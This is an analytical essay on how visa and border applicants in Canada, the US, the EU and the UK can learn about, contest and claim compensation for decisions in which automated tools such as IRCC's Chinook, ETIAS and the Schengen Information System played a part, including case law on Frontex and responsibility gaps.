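A visa office can run trials on thousands of files, but an applicant knows only her own. Suppose a consulate refuses the nurse from Accra in a letter saying that the officer was not satisfied she would leave at the end of her visit. To challenge a machine's part in that refusal, she needs

- notice that a system handled her file, and of what it did,
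- reasons that give the real grounds, so that if an officer refused her because of a flag, the letter mentions the flag,
- access to the data, because she can't correct a record that confuses her with a namesake if she never sees it,
- somebody with the power to change the outcome while she can still make the trip.

Canada is a good example of how far applicants can get in learning about and contesting a machine's part in a decision, because its immigration department has published a lot about its tools and Canadian courts have heard several challenges to one of them.

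### What Canadian applicants can find out

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a department to tell people beforehand that a system will make or help make a decision. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the department must also publish an explanation of how the system works, explain to each person how and why the decision was made, and keep records. But the immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told Jagannathan, in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that the records applicants can get contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. Applicants also have no formal way to challenge how a tool classified them.

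*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2026) compares the official account of Canada's visitor-visa tool with what applicants say online. The official account consisted of IRCC's impact assessment and the National Research Council's review. The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. Only three of the 42 topics were specifically about visitor visas, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts in those topics, about 5% of the total. They describe three gaps.

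- The *epistemic* gap concerns who can understand the system. The tool is a decision tree, whose branches a person can read, and IRCC kept it partly for that reason when reviewers suggested trying more complex models. Applicants never see the tree. They compare bank balances and try to guess how much money is enough. The study takes its title from a post about a traveller with a four-hour layover and C$1,500, whom Canada had refused a transit visa for insufficient funds.
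- The *jurisdictional* gap concerns where people apply from. IRCC describes one system that treats everyone by the same rules, while applicants ask whether their passport, a US visa or the choice of visa office changes the result. The impact assessment covers bias testing by gender but says little about nationality.
- The *temporal-relational* gap concerns waiting. IRCC rates the tool's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Applicants write about weddings, job offers and, in one case, a baby due in November whose grandparents Canada had already refused once.

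The study draws on about 160 posts by people who chose to write in English on Reddit, so it can't show how common these problems are, and Das and colleagues don't treat the posts as representative. People who get their visas quickly have little reason to post. The study also can't show that the tool caused any of the refusals or delays, because the people posting didn't know what it had done with their files, and their suspicions about nationality may be wrong. The epistemic gap is the study's best-supported finding, because the posts are direct evidence of what these applicants could not work out.

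Guesswork causes problems for the department too. Das and colleagues warn that it may encourage applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which would mean more checks and longer waits for others. An honest applicant who borrows money from a cousin to reach the bank balance rumoured to be required may look like a fraudster.

IRCC told Jagannathan that its officers assess everyone fairly regardless of country, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But those reasons can't explain the sorting because, according to the impact assessment, officers don't know the tool's rules and receive no information about its analysis. This protects their judgement from the machine's influence, but it also means an officer can write an honest refusal letter without mentioning that a tool sent the file to the slow queue.

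### Chinook and the Haghshenas case

Most of the Canadian court cases are about Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC has used since 2018. It arranges information from the department's case database in columns, such as age and marital status, so that officers can work through many applications quickly. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. Meurrens on Immigration quotes a court affidavit about the message that officers see when they open Chinook. The message says that the program does not replace reading the documents, and that officers should write their own note if the generated one doesn't reflect their reasons. IRCC maintains that Chinook uses no AI and makes no recommendations.

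Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a lift and escalator business in Canada. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused him in March 2022. She wrote in her notes that his revenue forecasts were speculative, because he expected a profit of over $540,000 in the first year but gave no evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, had produced the decision.

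Haghshenas lost his case in the Federal Court, *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Justice Henry Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had "assembled" some of the input, which IRCC would dispute, but held that this did not matter. On judicial review, a Canadian court asks whether a decision is reasonable given the evidence and the reasons, and in Brown's view the answer is the same "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He also held that the duty of fairness to work-permit applicants is low, since nobody abroad has an unqualified right to enter Canada. Officers needn't warn applicants of a coming refusal, and applicants have to ask for the officer's notes because they needn't be sent with the refusal letter.

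The ruling is a weak guide to Chinook itself. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* points out that nobody had briefed the court on how the program worked. The principle is sensible up to a point, because reading the file in a spreadsheet doesn't make a well-founded refusal unfair. But Canadian courts normally don't reweigh the evidence, and they presume that the officer considered all of it. That restraint makes sense if the officer did consider it all. A program that summarises the file and supplies the refusal text makes it easier to skip the documents and still give reasons that look adequate.

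### What later rulings added

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces the cases that followed. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. Two other applicants won that year, in *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, because the officers' reasons were illogical or failed to address a study plan. In *Khosravi*, the judge added that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but he didn't find that Chinook had done so.

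The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024) went furthest. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian chemical engineer whose production business had closed during the pandemic, wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada and then start again. The officer saw no logical progression in this and thought Mehrara's ties to Iran were weak because her son would travel with her, although her husband was staying behind. Justice Michael Battista set the refusals aside because the officer had not dealt with the evidence.

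Mehrara's arguments about Chinook failed, though. She asked the court to stop presuming that officers who used Chinook had read everything, and Battista declined. He found that her estimate of how little time the officer had spent on the file rested on untested assumptions. He also ruled that the government didn't have to produce the officer's working notes or the Chinook spreadsheet, because the case depended on a mismatch between the evidence and the officer's reasons, which he could see without those documents. No risk indicator appeared on Mehrara's file, and the officer testified that she didn't know what risk indicators were.

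At the end of the judgment, however, Battista criticised the department for deleting all Chinook material every day, writing that this "may not reflect best practice". He suggested that the missing material might matter in another case, particularly one with a risk indicator.

Bringing that other case will be hard. The applicant's initial allegations determine what counts as relevant, so she has to claim that the tool affected the decision before she has seen any record of what it did. If she guesses, the court may call her claim speculative. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reports that this happened in *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024). If she asks for the records, the department may have deleted them on the day the officer used them. In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) similarly observes that applicants must prove the tool's effect but often can't get the information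 to do so.

Courts handle errors much better when they appear in the text of a decision. In November 2026 the Federal Court overturned a tribunal's decision to strip a man of refugee status (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). The tribunal had quoted an earlier Federal Court ruling on whether harassment was a serious crime, the central question in the case, but the quotation did not exist. Justice Angus Grant would have overlooked a forgotten citation or an accurate paraphrase. Nobody argued that AI had invented the quotation, and the man's lawyer blames carelessness. Grant found it "completely unclear" where the quotation had come from, but he could overturn the decision without knowing.

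The Canadian residence refusal with invented job duties, mentioned earlier, was an error of this kind. The applicant, Kémy Adé, is a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, but the department described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The refusal was believed to be the first in which the department explicitly mentioned generative AI, according to the Toronto Star, as quoted by haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The department's own rules forbid using such tools to support decisions. Adé could challenge the refusal because she knew about the tool and could compare the false duties with her own application. When her lawyer asked for reconsideration, the department reopened the file, according to the Jamaica Gleaner. If a program had ranked her application as complex without her knowledge,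 she would have had no evidence to give her lawyer.

### Why court cases have quadrupled

About 6,400 immigration cases reached Canada's Federal Court in 2020, 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News. About 6,600 more followed in the first three months of 2026. Some immigration lawyers think automation is part of the cause. Jacqueline Bonisteel says refusals used to show that an officer had engaged with the evidence, but now mostly contain "canned lines". An officer refused a visitor visa to one of Nalini Reddy's clients because of her family ties in Canada, although only her partner was Canadian and her children, relatives and friends were all in the Philippines.

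The immigration minister's press secretary, Taous Ait, replied that no single factor explains the increase. The department has received more applications than it has places for and has made record numbers of decisions, so more people have a decision to challenge. She also said that AI "plays no role in decision-making", although the department's tools approve eligibility in routine cases.

The court figures can't settle this argument, because the number of cases depends on both how many people the department refuses and what share of them sue. Suppose it refused 500,000 people in 2020 and 1.28% of them sued, which gives 6,400 cases. If refusals doubled by 2025 and the share rose to 2.8%, there would be 28,000 cases. The extra refusals would explain a doubling of cases, and something else would have to explain the higher share who sued. If refusals more than quadrupled, they could explain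 the whole increase without any change in that share.

Even a rise in the share of people who sue wouldn't prove that automation was responsible. Tighter immigration limits or hurried officers who didn't use Chinook could have the same effect. The timing is also weak evidence. IRCC introduced Chinook in 2018, but the 2020 caseload was in line with the previous decade. The first sharp rise came in 2021, before IRCC extended its triage tool to all overseas visitor-visa applications.

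IRCC could test the claim properly because it introduced its tools at different times. Its *Question Period Note* (2026) dates the visitor-visa expansion to January 2022, the tool for one group of work permits to late 2023 and the tools for overseas spouses to May 2024. For each scheme, IRCC could calculate what share of refusals the court overturned or the government conceded, before and after the tool arrived, and compare the results with schemes that had no tool. Other changes would still complicate the comparison, but it would be far more informative than a national total.

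Whatever the cause, the extra cases make the court, which has 44 judges, less useful to applicants. Andrew Koltun, a lawyer in Ontario, has an Afghan client who won in court. The department then refused him again, with reasons copied from the first decision. The client's first case took about a year to reach a hearing, and his second had waited a year and a half without getting a date. An applicant who wins normally gets an order for another officer to look at the case, and that officer may still refuse the visa. By the time the court ruled, the nurse's three weeks with her sister would be long past.

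### American visa refusals and revocations

Someone who is refused a visa at a US consulate usually can't challenge the refusal in court, because of a doctrine called *consular nonreviewability*. US courts make an exception if the refusal burdens a US citizen's constitutional rights, but even then they mostly ask only whether the government has given a reason that is legitimate on its face and offered in good faith.

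In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court kept that exception narrow. A consular officer had refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of Sandra Muñoz, a US citizen, citing only a provision about people likely to engage in unlawful activity. About three years later, during the couple's lawsuit, the government disclosed that the officer believed the husband belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denied. The Court held that a citizen has no constitutional right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so Muñoz couldn't use such a right to demand a fuller explanation. The case did not involve a machine, but a citizen who suspected that a spouse was refused because of a faulty watchlist match would face the same obstacle. American law usually requires that applicants be told which legal provision a refusal is based on, but it exempts refusals on criminal and security grounds, where a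 database match is most likely to matter.

The government can also revoke a visa at any time. Congress has barred courts from reviewing a revocation unless it is the only ground for deporting the person. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and look for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials called the programme "Catch and Revoke". Axios relied on unnamed officials and did not establish how accurate the software was or which students lost their visas because of it. By August 2025 the department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas, but that total doesn't show how many cases began with an AI flag.

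Officials have described simpler methods in court. At a trial in July 2025, a Department of Homeland Security official testified that analysts had written reports on student protesters, taking many of the names from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hostility to Israel. In another case, officials said that staff had run about 1.3 million foreign students' names through an FBI crime database and got about 6,400 matches. The government then terminated thousands of students' immigration records. One student's match came from a reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped.

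After students sued and judges issued orders in dozens of cases, the government restored the records. The students could sue because they were in the United States and were contesting their student records, not a consular refusal. Their lawsuits also revealed to the public how the matching worked. For AI-assisted revocations, there is good evidence of a plan but very little evidence of how the software performed, and the people best placed to expose its mistakes have few ways to bring a case to court.

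### Rights to information in the EU

EU data protection law gives someone subject to a solely automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the system had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the material and decide how much of it she may have.

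A visa office that followed this ruling might tell the nurse that the system sent her file for closer examination because she had no earlier European visa, and that one completed trip would have changed the result. Her right to be told depends on whether the system's output counts as a decision. Citing the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, she could argue that it does if officers draw strongly on it.

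The EU has added a separate procedure for ETIAS. Karaiskou and Vavoula explain that an applicant can ask either the Central Unit or the responsible National Unit to show her the data it holds on her and to correct or delete mistakes. The unit must answer within 30 days. If it won't make a correction, it must give its reasons in writing and tell her how to challenge them. She can also complain to a data protection authority and appeal against a refusal in the courts of the country that refused her.

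These rights are much stronger than those of an applicant at an American consulate, but they could be difficult to use from abroad. Suppose the teacher from São Paulo wants to visit Lisbon and a Finnish record produces a hit. Her file goes to Finland, so if the Finnish unit refuses her, she must appeal there, under Finnish law. If the error is in a record that a third country supplied, correcting it may take even longer. Karaiskou and Vavoula note that some governments have misused Interpol notices against political opponents, so a dissident might have to ask the state that persecutes her to withdraw the notice.

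The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem for ordinary visas in 2020. It ruled that a country refusing a visa because another member state objects must name that state, give the specific ground for refusal and tell the applicant where to ask about remedies there. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that harms them, but components of the EU's large border databases don't have to comply until the end of 2030.

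### Rights to human review in the UK

British law used to have the same restriction on solely automated decisions as EU law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has loosened it. The EU forbids such decisions unless a law or contract allows them or the person consents. The UK now generally permits them, as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or biometric identification.

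The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than EU legislation does, as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so having an officer click "confirm" without looking shouldn't be enough to escape the rules. But ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and the government could define it loosely for its own visa offices. The British approach also leaves it to the applicant to ask for human review. If a machine wrongly refuses 1,000 people and only 50 ask, the other 950 refusals stand.

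Neither set of rights helps people much when a tool only sorts their cases. If the Home Office's software marks a couple's marriage red, they will meet an official before anyone decides their case, so the Home Office can say the decision wasn't solely automated. It can also withhold personal data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control. It has to justify this case by case, but a couple who don't know what the file contains will struggle to argue that the Home Office is wrong.

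Asylum seekers whose claims the Home Office refuses can generally appeal to an independent body that considers the evidence afresh. If an AI summary left out part of an applicant's interview, her lawyer can point to the missing part without proving that the caseworker relied on the summary. A full appeal therefore makes it much less important to know what the machine did. Visitors seldom get a full appeal, so they depend far more on the authority's records.

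### A record the applicant can use

An authority could attach to every refusal a short record of the systems that handled the file, the group or flag each one produced, whether the officer saw it, and when she opened the supporting documents. Canada already does part of this. Mehrara's file recorded that the officer had used Chinook and that there were no risk indicators. Adding the triage group and the opening times would take little work, and the opening times would be far better evidence of how long officers spend on a file than the competing estimates. For example, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, told Jagannathan that internal IRCC figures suggest less than two minutes per temporary-residence application.

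Authorities object that disclosure helps people cheat. That is a good reason to withhold exact thresholds or the details of a fraud rule, but a weak reason to hide from an applicant that a tool classed her file as complex. The authority can show sensitive details to a judge, as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets. To do so, it must keep those details rather than delete them every evening.

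Giving people more information might also lead to more lawsuits in courts that are already overloaded. The authority could avoid many of these lawsuits by letting a second officer, who hasn't seen the first officer's conclusion, correct obvious mistakes within a couple of weeks. A quick correction would usually help a visitor more than a judgment a year and a half later.

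## Who is responsible when a joint decision is wrong

A record of the systems that handled a file helps an applicant show that something went wrong. She still has to find out who must answer for it, and a border decision may pass through so many offices that each can blame another. "Responsible" also has three senses here, which people often confuse.

- Blame: somebody acted badly and deserves criticism or punishment.
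- Repair: somebody must pay for the damage or put it right, whether or not they were at fault.
- Explanation: somebody must give an account of what happened and why.

Blame and the duty to compensate can fall on different people. When a customs officer with good grounds for suspicion opens a harmless crate and breaks a vase, nobody deserves blame, but the owner may still have a fair claim to the price of the vase.

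### Whether anybody is left to blame

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee how it will behave. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for those actions. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

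Much border software, such as a program that compares passport numbers with a list, does what its makers expect. The argument fits a language model better, since nobody at the Home Office or OpenAI chooses which sentence of an asylum interview a summary will leave out. But officials who put such a tool into service know that it is unpredictable, and they deserve blame if they didn't test it properly or ignored the results. That leaves a gap only for mistakes that careful testing would not have revealed.

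Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, worries about the opposite problem, that people will blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts stressed the operators' errors although the control room had given them misleading information. An officer who has one minute for each flag is in a similar position, because the file has the officer's signature on the refusal but doesn't name the people who set the threshold and the staffing level.

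Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for what they call meaningful human control over a system (*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, 2018).

- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do, and who also understands that others may fairly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

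A rule that turns away a kidney donor the night before her entry ban expires fails the tracking condition if the officials who wrote it would have wanted an exception. Tracing often fails at a border because no one person has both kinds of understanding it requires. The developer knows how the tool works but thinks of the refusals as the officer's business. The officer knows that she must answer for the refusals but does not know how the tool works. Training her might solve this, as might requiring a senior official to learn the tool's limits and sign for its use, roughly as Canada requires a deputy head's approval for systems at its third impact level.

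Many lawyers would reply that the gap hardly matters when the user is a state. The authority chose the tool and used it to exercise public power, so it must answer for the result, just as it must for an employee's mistake. This argument is convincing for repair and explanation, since neither requires a guilty person. In 2020, a court in The Hague even treated a lack of understanding as the authority's own failing. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that the court quoted an advisory opinion on self-learning systems. According to the opinion, an authority that relies even partly on such a system can't properly justify its decisions, because its staff don't understand why the system found a link.

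The reply is less convincing when applied to blame. If only "the authority" is ever at fault, rather than anyone inside it, a manager who gave officers too little time has no personal reason to act differently next year. The reply also depends on there being only one authority.

### One wrong record

Suppose the nurse from Accra lands at Schiphol with her visa. A week earlier, a clerk in an Italian immigration office was entering a ban on another woman with the same name. He opened the wrong file and copied the nurse's birth date and passport number into the Schengen Information System. The Dutch guard gets a hit. He checks the name, birth date and passport number, and they all correspond, so he confirms the match and refuses her entry. She flies home and loses her fare and her three weeks with her sister.

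The guard did the required check, which could not have revealed the mistake because it correctly matched her to a record that was wrong. But if she told him that she had never been to Italy, and the Entry/Exit System showed no earlier visit, he had reason to ask the Italians what the ban was based on, and he owed it to her to do so. Each Schengen country has a SIRENE bureau that handles such questions. He deserves some blame if he ignored her, but much less if his manager allowed no time for a call.

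The guard's agency refused the traveler, so it owes her an explanation and a way to contest the refusal. Once the agency learns of the mistake, it should withdraw the refusal and remove it from her record. It also has to answer for the guard's working conditions, because he didn't choose them.

The Italian office made the original error, so it must correct the ban, tell the Dutch, and explain how one woman's details ended up in another's record. The clerk's slip was small. The office is more to blame if it let one person enter a five-year ban without a second person checking it, since such slips are bound to happen. It should also bear most of the cost, because it could have prevented the mistake most cheaply.

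eu-LISA, the agency that runs the central database, doesn't check whether an Italian ban is deserved. It owes her a system that stores what the Italians entered and keeps logs of who entered it. The logs matter a great deal. Forti (2024), in *Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures*, warns that when databases draw on many sources and serve many purposes, it may be impossible to identify who entered the bad data.

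The vendor of the matching software probably owes her nothing, because its program matched the records correctly. If the program had treated two differently spelled surnames as the same, the vendor might be responsible for a poor design, and the authority might be responsible for setting the program to accept loose matches. Forti lists spelling errors and mistakes in converting names to the Latin alphabet among the common faults in EU border databases.

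The nurse has suffered a serious loss, though nobody in the chain has done anything very bad. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. If the law compensated her only when she could prove one person's serious fault, she would probably get nothing.

Under the EU's current rules for the Schengen Information System, she can bring a claim about an alert in the courts of any member state. Under the 2006 version, the state she sued would have had to compensate her. The state that entered the wrong data would then have had to reimburse it, unless the state she sued had itself misused the data.

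### Who answers for what in ETIAS

ETIAS divides the work further. The table follows the regulation by the European Parliament and Council.

| Body | What it does | What it should answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eu-LISA | Builds and runs the information system | Technical faults and security failures |
| Frontex, through the Central Unit | Checks hits, writes the risk indicators and audits how applications are processed | Careless checks and badly designed indicators |
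| The state or Europol, whichever entered a watchlist record | Checks the data before entry and at least once a year afterwards | Inaccurate or outdated records |
| The National Unit | Assesses the risk and decides | The refusal and the reasons for it |

Data protection law also distinguishes between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Frontex is a controller for the central system, and each National Unit is a controller for its own country's use of that system. eu-LISA is a processor, except on the system's security, where it is a controller.

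Article 63 provides compensation for damage caused by unlawful data processing or any other act that breaches the regulation. The injured person can claim from the member state or eu-LISA, depending on which committed the breach. Either escapes liability only to the extent that it proves it wasn't responsible for the event that caused the damage. This burden of proof helps travellers considerably, since they can't see inside the system. But the article has no separate paragraph for Frontex or Europol. Claims against Frontex have to rest on its duties as a data controller or on the EU's general rules about damage caused by its agencies.

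A refused applicant has to appeal in the country that signed the refusal, even if another country's opinion determined it. Suppose Finnish and Italian records both match the teacher from São Paulo, and Finland is responsible for her file. The Finnish unit consults the Italian unit, which has 60 hours to reply, and no reply counts as a positive opinion. If the Italian unit gives a negative opinion, the Finnish unit must refuse her. The only exception is a limited authorisation on humanitarian grounds, for reasons of national interest or because of international obligations. Europol has less power, since a National Unit can overrule its negative opinion if the unit records its reasons.

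The Finnish official in this example signs a refusal that she may think is wrong. She doesn't have to record her own reasons, because the regulation exempts refusals based on another state's negative opinion. The Italian unit must give reasons for its opinion, and they go into the application file. But the notice to the teacher only has to name the Finnish unit and the legal ground, such as "security risk". To examine the refusal properly, a Finnish court would have to look at the Italian opinion and perhaps the record behind it. Whether it may do so depends on Finnish law, and the regulation would be fairer if it let every appeal court do so.

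A badly designed risk indicator can also do harm even when nobody is refused. If the Central Unit wrote one that singled out teachers from one city for no good reason, some could miss their flights even though the National Unit cleared them all. Frontex would be the natural body to hold responsible for that harm.

### The Frontex rulings

Frontex has long argued that member states take the decisions and it only helps them. On 18 December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a strong form of this argument in two cases. Both were about joint action in which each party could blame the other, though neither involved software.

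The first concerned a Syrian couple and their four children, who reached the Greek island of Milos in October 2016 and said they wanted asylum. A few days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye in a joint return operation. They fled to Iraq because they feared Türkiye would send them back to Syria. The EU's General Court had dismissed their claim in 2023 because Frontex had no power to assess return decisions or asylum applications, according to *Joint return operations* (2025), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

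In *WS and Others v Frontex* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set most of that judgment aside. It distinguished two tasks that the General Court had treated as one. Only Greece could judge whether a return decision was justified, but Frontex had to verify that a written, enforceable decision existed for each passenger. The list Greece had sent Frontex was of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show whether they had return decisions. The judges also held that Greece's liability for what happened on the flight did not rule out Frontex's.

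This reasoning applies fairly well to ETIAS. The Central Unit can't refuse anyone, but it must check hits. If its staff confirmed them without opening the records behind them, Frontex could hardly defend itself by saying that a National Unit makes the decision. The parallel is imperfect because the Court relied on duties in the law on return operations, and nobody has yet tested the ETIAS regulation in this way.

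The second case reduces the evidence that victims must first provide. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, said that Greek police had forced him and 21 others back out to sea from the island of Samos in April 2020 while a Frontex surveillance plane flew overhead. The police had taken the group's phones, so he had little evidence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), victims in his position need only offer *prima facie* evidence, enough to make the claim credible at first sight. His own statement and a press article were sufficient. The General Court should then have obtained the relevant information from Frontex, because demanding conclusive proof could have given the agency immunity in practice.

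A traveller wrongly flagged by a database has the same difficulty, since the authority holds nearly all the evidence. She could offer her refusal letter and an old passport, and ask the court to order the authority to disclose its logs. Frontex would answer that the Court was protecting people who were highly vulnerable when they needed to collect evidence, and that a traveller who is safely at home is not. That difference is real, but she still has no access to the logs.

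Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* welcomes the rulings for ending the image of Frontex as a "mere executor". The rulings don't guarantee anyone compensation, though. The Court sent both cases back to the General Court, where applicants must show unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them (EU Law Analysis, 2026).

Causation is the difficult element. The Court held that the agency's conduct must be the "determining cause" of the damage, not just something without which the damage would not have happened. A free choice by the victim can break the causal link, but the judges refused to treat a frightened family like a company weighing commercial risks. If fleeing to Iraq was a reasonable response to the danger, the link may hold even though the family chose to go. By similar reasoning, a wrongly refused traveller might recover the cost of a sensible new route, but probably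 not the profits she had hoped to make from a business deal in Lisbon.

The Court did not decide whether Frontex and Greece were jointly and severally liable, which would let the family claim the full amount from either and leave the two to divide the cost, because it held that the family had raised the point inadmissibly. Before the ruling, Favi's *The Shared Responsibility of Frontex and the Member States* had identified the practical problem of which court is competent. The EU's courts can order Frontex, but not Greece, to pay, and a claim against Greece belongs in a Greek court. A family may therefore need to bring two lawsuits for one injury, in two countries and under two sets of rules.

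*Time to ring the Bell* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) describes a wider weakness in court oversight. While the EU's court was tightening the rules for Frontex, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a case about Italy's cooperation with Libya on rescues at sea was inadmissible. Governments therefore have less to fear in court if a partner outside Europe stops people before they arrive. Carlier and Frasca also observe that authorities present border operations as technical matters when they are exercises of public power. A shared database is particularly easy to present as technical.

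### Whose decision it is in law

Someone can answer for a decision only if the law recognises it as one. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act treats a computer program's decision as the minister's own, so the traveller knows whom to sue and the government can't disown the decision because a computer made it. But the section doesn't provide reasons for a decision if nobody had any, and it would be unreasonable to blame a minister personally for a file she never saw.

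An Australian tax case shows what can happen without such a rule. Mr Pintarich owed A$1.17 million and asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debt. According to Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes*, an official entered information into a computer-based template, which produced a letter in December 2014. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. He paid, but the office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

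In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia found for the tax office by two to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, under the majority's test, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had not considered whether to cancel the interest, so there had been no decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation. The Tax Institute (2018) records that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

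The majority presumably feared that a computer error could bind the state to pay out or give up money without any official's agreement. That concern is fair, but the ruling lets an agency keep the convenience of automatic letters and disown any that prove inconvenient. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warns that the tax office could use the same argument in other cases. An immigration office's template could similarly tell a student that her stay has been extended. She might give up her flight home, and a month later the office could say that nobody had made a decision and that she has overstayed.

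The test can also hurt someone who is refused. Australia's main judicial review statute lets people challenge "decisions", so if a program's refusal isn't one, the person may be unable to challenge it under that statute, although other routes to court may exist. *Deliberation and automation*, an Australian article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of the word. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice took the opposite approach to the Australian majority and treated a computed credit score as a decision because banks relied on it so heavily. An authority that wants the benefits of automation ought to accept the European approach, at least when the person had good reason to believe what the letter said.

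### What the maker of the system owes

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Once the postponed rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, build in logging and write instructions. The deployer will have to follow the instructions, make sure any data it controls are relevant, watch for problems, and keep the logs for at least six months. An authority that builds its own tool has both sets of duties, and an authority that substantially modifies someone else's tool can have both too.

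This division is sensible because it gives each duty to the party that can perform it. A vendor can measure how often its software confuses two faces in good light, but it can't make an airport replace its lamps. However, the Act is mainly about supervision. A traveller can complain to a regulator and in some cases demand an explanation, but the Act doesn't give her compensation. It also wouldn't help the nurse at Schiphol, because it covers only AI, and comparing a passport number with a list doesn't require AI.

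Contracts decide how the authority and the vendor share the cost. Suppose an authority pays €2 million a year for matching software, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A faulty update causes 5,000 wrong refusals, each costing a traveller €1,000. If the authority compensates everyone, it pays €5 million and can recover at most €2 million. The travellers aren't parties to the contract, so the cap shouldn't reduce what the authority owes them. The EU has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, but these leave liability for the parties to negotiate.

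A contract can also make an explanation impossible. Biber reports that in Trelleborg, a Swedish town that automated decisions on social assistance, neither officials nor the company that developed the system satisfactorily explained how it worked. When a journalist asked for the code, the town called it a trade secret, and he had to go to court to establish that it was a public document. Border authorities should at least secure the right to inspect the code and logs and to show them to a judge.

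The EU has also revised its product liability rules, which make manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even without proof of negligence. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses.

The directive will be of little use to most travellers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, which are the usual results of a wrong refusal. It could help a boy in an EU country if faulty age-estimation software classed him as an adult and he developed a diagnosed illness after months among adult strangers. He would still have to answer the company's argument that an official made the decision.

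The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to bring claims for harm caused by AI. As Forti describes it, courts would presume in certain conditions that a defendant's breach of the AI Act had caused the harm. He doubted that migrants would have the means to use the directive. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Five ways to divide responsibility

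The simplest proposal is to make the authority that signs the refusal liable to the traveller for any mistake behind it, including mistakes in others' records and software. The traveller then has only one authority to complain to, and that authority is better placed to recover the money from whoever caused the mistake. The weakness is that Finland, for example, could have to pay for an Italian opinion it could not legally reject. A right of reimbursement, like the one in the 2006 rules, would remove most of this unfairness.

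Others would make each body answer only for the part it controls. This is close to the Court's approach to Frontex. Forti similarly wants governments to settle who is accountable for what before they start using such systems. Dividing responsibility by control is the fairest arrangement among the institutions, and it gives each a reason to do its job well. But the traveller has to work out which part failed, and if she sues the wrong body she may lose her case.

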